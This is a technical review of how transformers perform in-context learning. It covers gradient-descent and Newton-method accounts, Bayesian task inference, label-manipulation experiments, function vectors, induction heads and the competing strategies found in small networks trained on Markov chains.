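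| After layer | Remaining output at x = 1 | Remaining output at x = 2 | Query token's second entry | Implied weight | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The prediction approaches 6, and its error halves at each layer because 1 − 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. A step size of 0.2 would reach 6 in one layer, and any step size above 0.4 would make the error grow. When the inputs have several dimensions, the error in each direction is multiplied by its own factor, but the same step size applies to all of them, so plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

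The construction puts an input and its output in the same token, but language models and Garg's transformers receive them as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer can copy the output into the input's token. They then trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, which succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax. The trained network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before its loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token, as it would if that layer were copying. The previous-token head in the induction circuit copies information in a similar way.

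### What a single trained layer learns

Training a single linear attention layer does produce the constructed weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on problems with ten examples and ten input dimensions. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers damped the updates and applied the layer 50 times, its loss kept falling, as it did for gradient descent.

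Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that something close to this is the best that such a layer can do. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the lowest loss comes from one ordinary gradient step. Otherwise it comes from one preconditioned step, which has a different step size for each direction. When the inputs have variance λᵢ in direction *i* and there are *n* examples, the optimal step size is

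stepᵢ = 1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

With two directions of variance 10 and 1 and ten examples, the step sizes are about 0.08 and 0.45. As the number of examples grows, they approach 0.1 and 1, which would cancel the difference in variance. The extra term keeps the steps smaller when there are few examples. The step sizes are part of the trained weights, so they reflect the inputs seen in training and can't adjust to an unusual prompt. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a similar result for one layer of linear attention.

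These theorems are less surprising than they sound, because a single linear layer is so limited. It can only add up products of three numbers, two from the same example and one from the query. If *w* changes sign, every yᵢ changes sign, and the prediction should too. Only products that contain yᵢ exactly once change sign with *w*, and they all depend on the examples through the sum of yᵢxᵢ. This means a preconditioned gradient step from zero is essentially the only useful thing the layer can compute. Garg's weak baseline, the average of yᵢxᵢ, is also one gradient step from zero. The full transformer did far better, so it must do more than take one step.

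### Which algorithm do deeper networks run?

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of ordinary transformers of different depths with those of textbook methods. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Those with eight or more layers matched least squares. When the outputs contained noise, large networks instead matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian statistics prescribes, which is the noise variance divided by the variance of the entries of *w*.

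Akyürek and colleagues also looked inside a network trained on four-dimensional problems. A probe could read the sum of yᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares estimate of *w* from about layer 12. This order matches textbook methods, which compute the sum before solving for *w*. However, the best probes were nonlinear and may have done some of the calculation themselves. As a check, the researchers trained another network on prompts that all had the same *w*, so it had nothing to learn in context. The sum was much harder to recover from that network.

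Von Oswald and colleagues found that deep linear-attention networks did better than gradient descent with the same number of steps. A variant that they call GD++ fits them much more closely. At each step it also transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If XXᵀ has the values 10 and 1 in two directions and γ is 0.05, one such transformation reduces them to 2.5 and 0.9. The ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, and a single step size then suits both directions much better. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a separate step size and γ for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also increased the loss this time, so the case that the network runs this particular algorithm is weaker than it was for one layer.

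Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, an AI safety term for trained networks that themselves run an optimization process. These networks minimize only the squared error on the examples in the prompt.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that ordinary transformers with softmax attention use a faster method. Their main comparison is with the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate *M* of the inverse of S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ:

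M ← 2M − MSM,  w = M Σ yᵢxᵢ

In the earlier example, *S* is 5 and the sum of yᵢxᵢ is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, Newton's method gives estimates of the weight of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent also begins with 1 and 1.5, but it doesn't reach 1.875 until its fourth step or 1.992 until its eighth. Each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach the same estimate. A transformer running Newton's method would therefore improve from layer to layer very differently from one running gradient descent.

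To measure this improvement, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer as Garg and colleagues had. They froze it, trained a new readout for each layer, and compared the readouts' errors with each algorithm's errors after different numbers of steps. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of these steps.

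They then made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving the inputs a variance of 100 in half of their 20 directions and 1 in the other half. They rotated these directions differently for each prompt, so no fixed set of step sizes stored in the weights could have solved the problem. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

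These results are strong evidence that these networks don't take one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence that they use Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method (one that uses the curvature of the error), showed the same linear match with depth, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also note a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can converge as fast as Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. The disagreement between this account and GD++ may therefore be smaller than it seems.

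The trained network also can't be running the circuit that Fu and colleagues constructed by hand. That circuit performs one Newton iteration per layer and needs eight more layers for setup and readout, so 12 layers would allow only four iterations. According to Fu and colleagues, an earlier construction used 13 layers per iteration. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a construction that needs only two layers of linear attention for one iteration of matrix inversion. With added feedforward layers, its transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, in which the outputs are categories.

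The readouts that Fu and colleagues trained are a kind of probe. Patching the intermediate estimate would test more directly whether the later layers respond to the change as Newton's method would.

### When do extra layers help?

The depth a network needs depends on what differs between prompts. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyse linear-attention networks that mostly reuse the same weights in every layer. Such a network with *L* layers takes *L* preconditioned gradient steps, so the effect of depth can be calculated.

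When the inputs vary equally in all directions, extra layers help only if the prompt is short. Without noise, a very deep network can reach zero error once there are as many examples as input dimensions, while a single layer approaches zero error only as the examples come to far outnumber the dimensions.

Long prompts also don't require depth when the inputs vary more in some directions than others, as long as this pattern is the same in every prompt. Training can then store the right preconditioner in the weights, and one step is enough. But the resulting network can fail if the variances change. If the variance in some direction was σ in training and is σ′ in a new prompt, each layer multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − σ′/σ. If the variance is 1.5 times as large, the factor is −0.5 and the error still shrinks. If it is three times as large, the factor is −2, so each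 layer doubles the size of the error and a deeper network does worse than a shallow one. A failure like this could explain why some transformers trained for regression do badly on prompts unlike those in training, even though they have learned a real algorithm.

Depth matters most in the third case, where the directions of high and low variance change from prompt to prompt. The weights can't hold a preconditioner that suits every prompt, so the network has to use the examples to correct for the differences. Bordelon and colleagues find that extra layers then reduce the error even with unlimited examples. This agrees with the experiment on rotated inputs by Fu and colleagues, although their transformer had softmax attention and different weights in each layer.

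For this case, the theory predicts a loss made up of separate terms for training time, width, depth and prompt length:

loss = c₁ t^(−β₁) + c₂ N^(−β₂) + c₃ L^(−β₃) + c₄ P^(−β₄)

Here *t* is the number of training steps, *N* the width, *L* the number of layers and *P* the number of examples. Widening the network reduces only the second term, so it cannot make up for too few layers. All of this concerns variation in the inputs, but depth may also help for a different reason when the possible tasks branch like a tree.

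### Computing a representation first

Real tasks are rarely linear in the raw input. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a feedforward block can first transform the inputs, and an attention layer can then take a gradient step on the transformed examples. When they tested this by training a transformer on sine waves, it behaved much like a conventional network whose last layer takes one gradient step on the examples.

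Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, looked for this division of labour in 12-layer transformers. Their outputs follow

y = w · Φ(x) + noise

where Φ is a small random neural network that stays the same in every prompt, while *w* changes. The best strategy is to compute Φ(x) for every input and then run ridge regression on the results. The transformer can store Φ in its weights, but it has to learn *w* from the examples. The trained transformers came close to the lowest possible error.

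Guo and colleagues used linear probes to follow the computation through the layers. In one run, where Φ had four layers, Φ(x) was most readable at the input tokens at layer 5 and had reached the output tokens by layer 6. From layer 7, the best prediction became steadily more readable. Simpler versions of Φ appeared in earlier layers. In the upper layers, Φ(x) became harder to read again, while the prediction kept improving. The division between computing Φ(x) and making the prediction was sharper in some runs than in others.

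In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues cut a trained transformer at layer 4 and kept only the upper part. They gave it ordinary linear regression problems, without Φ, through a new input layer. When the input layer was a one-layer transformer, the combination came close to the best possible error. A one-layer transformer on its own did no better than a trivial guess, so the upper layers must have done most of the regression. Simpler input layers, which only rearranged the numbers, gave worse but still reasonable results. Because the new input layer was trained to work with the upper layers, this experiment shows that those layers can do regression, while the evidence that they do so in the original network comes from the probes.

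A variant that used sequences gave more detailed evidence. Each vector in the sequence depended, through Φ, on the three before it. The transformer first gathered the recent vectors at each position and computed Φ from them. It then copied the previous position's Φ to the current position, where it could be paired with the vector it helps predict. It did not copy Φ from positions further back, which the regression does not need.

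These experiments support a mixed version of the layer-by-layer claim, in which the early layers compute a function Φ that the network learned in training, and the later layers use the examples to repeatedly improve an estimate. Φ(x) has to be computed first because the regression takes it as input. Guo and colleagues caution that their data are synthetic and their Φ is idealised.

### Do language models do gradient descent on their examples?

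Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that they do. The argument starts from an algebraic identity. Training a linear layer W₀ by gradient descent adds a sum of terms eᵢxᵢᵀ to its weights, where xᵢ is an input and eᵢ is a scaled error signal. Applied to a new vector *q*, the updated layer gives

(W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ) q = W₀q + Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · q)

The second term on the right is linear attention with keys xᵢ and values eᵢ. Dai and colleagues conclude that attention to the examples acts like an update to the model's weights, which they call implicit fine-tuning. They also compare in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on real tasks and find similar behaviour on several measures.

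The identity is correct but proves little by itself, because it holds for any values. The sum is a gradient step only if the values are error signals for some loss that the step reduces, and the algebra doesn't guarantee this. A linear attention head that only copied earlier tokens could be rewritten the same way. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on the comparison with real fine-tuning.

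Shen and colleagues dispute that comparison, partly because of the effect of example order. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas language models are sensitive to it. Using eight examples from a news-classification task, Shen and colleagues measured how much LLaMA-7B's predictions varied over ten different orders, and found that in-context learning and fine-tuning differed in their sensitivity. This rules out strict equivalence with batch gradient descent. It is a weaker argument against algorithms that process the examples one at a time, because they can depend on order too.

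Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built weights are very different from real ones. In a version of von Oswald's construction scaled to LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. However, if the network represented its vectors in rotated coordinates, it could do the same computation with matrices that had hardly any zeros. A better objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which can vary while the weights stay fixed. Softmax attention partly solves this problem, because its attention weights always add up to 1. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-J's weights kept changing during a stretch of training in which its few-shot accuracy hardly moved. An explanation that works only for one exact setting of the weights would not account for this.

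In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent on all of LLaMA-7B and on selected parts of it. The two changed the model's output probabilities differently, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. The researchers conclude that the equivalence of the two remains an open hypothesis.

Much of the disagreement is about which weights the examples are supposed to update. Dai and colleagues mean the language model's own weights, and Shen's experiments are direct evidence against that. Von Oswald and Akyürek hypothesise that the examples update a much smaller model that exists only in the activations. Fine-tuning LLaMA can't refute this second hypothesis, because nobody knows in advance what features the smaller model would use or what loss it would minimise. That also makes the hypothesis hard to test in a language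 model, and its success on regression problems is not enough to establish it there.

Later work has not settled how far pretrained transformers implement gradient descent. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still describes this as a topic of debate, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent as one of several theoretical accounts of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations give some reason to doubt that gradient descent is the main mechanism models use on ordinary few-shot prompts, because the heads that mattered most for accuracy were those that carry function vectors. Such prompts often call for a task the model already knows. Numerical regression with unfamiliar coefficients would be a better test of whether a language model runs a learning algorithm, because the model could not predict the output just by recognising a known task.

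## How does a transformer recognise a task and represent it?

When a few-shot prompt calls for a task the model already knows, the model has to identify the task from the examples rather than fit a new function. It then has to carry that result to the position where it gives the answer.

### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that language models acquire this ability from ordinary documents. In their account, every document has a latent variable, called a concept, that shapes the whole text. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and the same inference works on a few-shot prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi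 was Indian", GPT-3's most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

In Bayesian terms, the prediction is an average over all possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) · P(task)

P(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in training. P(prompt | task) measures how well the task accounts for the prompt.

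Suppose there are only two tasks, giving a person's nationality and giving their occupation, and the occupation task was nine times as common in training. The word after a name is the right nationality with probability 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task. If the names are equally likely under both tasks, each example that shows a nationality multiplies the odds of the nationality task by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

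| Examples in the prompt | Odds, nationality to occupation | P(nationality task) | P("Polish") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The examples don't teach the model anything about Marie Curie. They only shift weight towards a task that it can already do.

A real prompt joins separate examples in ways that ordinary documents do not. A biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for instance, so these joins give the model misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example helps distinguish the right task from the others more than the joins obscure the difference. The weight of a wrong task relative to the right one is then roughly exp(*n*·*r*), where *n* is the number of examples and *r* is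 a negative number, so it shrinks towards zero. They also trained small networks on artificial documents built this way. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, since the inputs also carry information about the task. LSTMs, an older kind of network without transformer attention, also learned in context from this data.

The theorem assumes that the right task is among those that generated the training documents. It therefore explains how a model could recognise a task, but not how it could learn a new one.

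There is also some evidence that language models are not strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which they violate the martingale property. Roughly, a learner has this property if its predictions do not drift, on average, when it receives further data drawn from those same predictions. A Bayesian learner must have it if the order of the data carries no information. But order does carry information in documents, and the networks that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to the order of the examples. The violation counts against the view that a model treats its examples as interchangeable data points, but less so against the broader idea that a prompt is evidence about a task.

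### Recognising a task and learning one

If examples mainly identify a known task, wrong labels should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights and up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. When they replaced the correct labels of 16 examples with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

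Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, as is usual. We would expect these drops under the Bayesian account, because the type of text and the set of possible labels both help to identify the task, even if the inputs are paired with the wrong labels.

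However, about half of the random labels in a two-label task are correct by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, one model with 6 billion weights lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a task from the inputs and labels, without using their pairing, and applying what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs. They measured recognition with random labels, which contain no useful mapping. To measure learning, they removed all instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt. The same film review might have the label "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next, so only the pairs could show what the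 labels meant.

Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed about the same across model sizes and numbers of examples. With eight examples, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above guessing. But accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with natural ones. Most of Min's experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, and correct pairs matter less for models of that size.

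Learning what "0" and "1" stand for is still a modest kind of learning. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may map the new labels onto a distinction it already knows, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

A harder test is to reverse the labels, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative". A model that follows the prompt completely should then score 0% against the true labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that the ability to follow reversed labels emerges with size. Some large models scored well below chance, while small models kept closer to the labels' usual meanings. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so they consistently followed neither the usual meanings nor the reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions weakened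 this ability, and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot reverse their labels at all. On two sentiment datasets, about half of their answers matched the reversed labels, which is what guessing would produce. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

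Knowledge from training seems to keep some influence on a model's predictions however many examples the prompt contains. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) finds that models use the labels in the examples and can learn truly new tasks, but that examples cannot fully overcome the associations formed in training. Labels closer to the query have more influence.

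### Function vectors

In 2023, two groups found that a single vector in a model's activations can hold much of what the model has inferred about the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, propose that the early layers compress the examples into a vector and that the later layers apply it to the query. In an ordinary run, the two jobs are hard to separate, because every layer can see both the examples and the query. They therefore used two runs:

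1. The model reads examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". The researchers save the residual stream at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer.
2. The model reads only the real query, "Corn →". At the same layer, the researchers replace the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector and let the run continue.

The examples are absent from the second run, so its only information about the task comes from the vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of normal few-shot prompting, compared with 10–20% without the vector.

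Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector matters when the examples are visible. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising letters, the model capitalised 77% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The model usually followed the vector even though later layers could still attend to the conflicting examples.

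In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the vector to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. From GPT-J's 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect across tasks. Most of these were in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the outputs of the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

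The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
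| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restored. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the output of the ten heads brought GPT-J to only 9.5% without examples. Hendel's higher figures come from replacing the residual stream at the best layer, on a different set of tasks.

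The vector also works in text that looks nothing like a few-shot prompt. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 55.2% of the time, versus 1.5% without it. With the French vector, the model continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

A function vector seems to trigger a procedure in the layers above it, rather than simply make certain output words more likely. When Todd and colleagues decoded the vector for plurals into words, they did get plural nouns. But when they built a new vector that favoured the same 100 top words as the antonym vector, it produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also lose their effect when they are added in late layers.

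Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. To make a model name the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, the model named the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a normal prompt with ten examples. The same method failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where the model was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the normal prompt.

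Neither group explained how the model computes the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples. Both groups also chose simple tasks that one vector could plausibly describe, and Hendel's tasks had one-token answers.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether models need the heads that carry function vectors by removing those heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked the heads with Todd's method on 26 tasks, removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks with ten examples each.

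Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, except in the smallest model, where the effects were similar. The gap was wider in larger models. In the reverse of the check described earlier, the researchers left the 2% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour intact, and removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, a top function-vector head was also around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

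Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many function-vector heads started out with strong induction behaviour, which faded as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

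The researchers suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop function vectors, and that the model then comes to rely on function vectors instead because they work better. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, which fits this account. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying also developed function-vector heads, so strong induction doesn't seem to be a necessary first stage.

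Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, heads with no significant induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them substantially harmed performance, which makes this explanation less likely.

### One small transformer, four strategies

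Nobody has a full list of the tasks in a language model's training data, so it is hard to tell whether the model recognises a task or learns it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used training data whose tasks are all known. They drew *K* random Markov chains over ten states and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and was typically 256 states long, and a two-layer transformer had to predict every next state.

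The network can memorise the *K* chains, work out which one produced the sequence, and use that chain's stored probabilities. It can instead generalise by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone, which also works for chains it has never seen. Either approach can use single states (how often each occurs) or pairs (which states follow which), giving four strategies.

| | From single states | From pairs |
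|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state according to how often it has occurred | Predict each state according to how often it has followed the current one |
| Memorising | Identify the chain from how often each state occurs, then use its stored probabilities | Identify the chain from which states follow which, then use its stored probabilities |

A simpler case with two states, *a* and *b*, shows why pairs are more informative. Suppose one chain switches state with probability 0.9 and another stays put with probability 0.9. Both spend half their time in each state, so the counts in the sequence *a b a b* don't distinguish them. But the sequence contains three switches, which have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first chain and 0.1³ = 0.001 under the second. The pairs therefore favour the first chain by 729 to 1.

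All four strategies are Bayesian. For the memorising strategies, the prior covers only the *K* training chains, and the prediction is

P(next = j | current = i) = Σₖ wₖ Tₖ(i → j)

where Tₖ(i → j) is the stored probability that chain *k* goes from *i* to *j*, and wₖ is the probability of chain *k* given the sequence. This is Xie's formula with a finite list of tasks. For the generalising strategies, the prior covers every chain that the random process could have produced. With pairs, the formula becomes the one that Edelman's statistical induction heads approximate, which adds 1 to every count. The difference between recognising a task and learning one is therefore a difference in the prior.

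Gibson and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of the four strategies throughout training. At first, the network generalised from single states for nearly every *K*. With few chains, it then memorised, initially using single states and gradually moving to pairs. With many chains, it switched abruptly to generalising from pairs. With an intermediate number, it generalised from pairs for a while and then memorised.

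### The two circuits

To find out how the network carries out each strategy, the researchers treated it as a graph in which every block sends its output to the blocks after it. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and kept the connections where this changed the prediction.

When the network generalises from pairs, it uses the same circuit as Edelman's statistical induction heads, in which the first layer attends one state back and the second layer does the matching. In this network, most of the information passes through the first feedforward block, although an induction head doesn't require one.

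When it memorises from pairs, the first layer again fetches the preceding state, but the rest of the circuit is different:

1. **Encode.** The first feedforward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
2. **Pool.** Attention in the second layer spreads over the whole sequence and averages these vectors, which gives φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
3. **Decode.** The second feedforward block combines φ with the current state to produce the probabilities for the next one.

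The encoding λ must be nonlinear. If it were a sum of one term for the earlier state and one for the later state, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs and could not separate the two chains in the example above. The circuit therefore needs one feedforward block before the averaging and another after it, which is why it takes two layers.

The average φ is a function vector, and this small network is an example of how one can arise from a sequence. Gibson and colleagues took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into a run on a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. During training, φ came to carry nearly all the information needed to identify the chain. Linear probes could read the probabilities of the different chains from φ better than they could read the pair frequencies, so φ seems to hold the weights wₖ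 in the Bayesian formula.

The single-state strategies use simpler versions of these circuits. Attention in the first layer averages over all the states. In the generalising strategy, the first feedforward block turns this average directly into a prediction. In the memorising strategy, the two feedforward blocks combine the average with the current state and retrieve the stored probabilities.

A function vector can also represent tasks the model hasn't memorised. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with only the encode, pool and decode steps. It generalised almost optimally without an induction head when the training data contained very many chains and φ had about 100 dimensions, enough for all 10 × 10 transition probabilities. Finding a function vector in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model is only recognising a known task.

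### Why the induction head appears suddenly

The abrupt switch to generalising from pairs needs both halves of the induction circuit. Let δ be the strength of the first layer's attention to the preceding state, and β the strength of the second layer's matching. In Edelman's simplified model, the first training step gave a useful push only to β. Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a few parameters and found a weak push on both:

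dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N),  dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)

Here *N* is the sequence length, *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly log *N*, and *I* and *F* are positive constants that depend on the chains. The push on δ arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps before. For ten states, *F* is only about 0.08. The push on β comes from a similar small correlation, summed over the whole sequence.

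At first, β and δ grow slowly and the loss barely changes. Once they are large enough, the softmax makes attention focus sharply and the loss drops. The theory predicts that the time to the drop grows roughly as N/log N when the network learns from the last position only, and experiments with simple gradient descent confirmed this. Removing the correlation behind *F* made δ grow with the square of time instead of in proportion to it, as predicted. With more sophisticated training methods and ways of encoding position, the theory does not account for some of the effects.

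### Two thresholds, and why generalisation can be temporary

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network never forms an induction head because it memorises the chains first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are.

Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture, ϑ·A + (1 − ϑ)·B, of the predictions of two circuits. Training increases ϑ whenever A gives the correct next state a higher probability than B does. The training signal that reaches A is proportional to ϑ, so the circuit with the larger weight learns faster and the other gets less and less signal. A small early difference can therefore decide which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

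Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, each with different starting weights, on 94 chains. Some formed the induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. When the researchers slowed down the part of the first layer that learns to attend to the preceding state, the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the second feedforward block the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence made memorising faster and raised the threshold tenfold. A limit on the network's storage would not explain why slowing down one circuit raised the threshold.

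Above the threshold, the network generalises at first but may later memorise instead. Memorising gives a lower training loss because it needs less evidence. A sequence of 256 states contains only 255 transitions from which to estimate 100 probabilities, whereas choosing one of 128 known chains takes seven bits. Training keeps reducing the loss, so the memorising circuit slowly takes over and the network gets worse on chains it hasn't seen. This is a form of overfitting, even though the network almost never sees the same sequence twice.

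The takeover is slower with more chains. The time for which the network generalises grows roughly as (7,000 − *K*)⁻², where *K* is the number of chains, so it is about 100 times as long when *K* is ten times closer to 7,000. Gibson and colleagues infer that the network would generalise indefinitely above about 7,000 chains. They could not observe this directly, but a separate estimate of the threshold, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, gave about 5,000.

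This upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. In the reduced model, it rose steeply with the number of dimensions in φ, and removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut it by a factor of ten. Making the encoder deeper had almost no effect. Identifying a chain is apparently easier than storing thousands of sets of probabilities and retrieving the right one. Garg and colleagues drew a new function for every prompt, so memorising functions would have helped their transformer little.

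### Competition between strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced the Markov-chain experiment and the four strategies in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They found that a weighted average of the four strategies reproduces a trained network's predictions almost perfectly. With the average's weights fitted only on sequences from the training chains, they could also predict how performance on new chains would rise and then fall. When they made the network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from pairs. A bigger network may generalise less on this task because it can memorise more easily.

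Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the competition as a trade-off between loss and complexity, and apply the Bayesian idea to training itself:

log [P(memorise) / P(generalise)] = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here *t* is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The penalty dominates early in training, so the model uses the simpler, generalising strategy. The loss term grows with training and eventually outweighs the penalty, unless there are so many tasks that the penalty is very large or ΔL is close to zero. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs.

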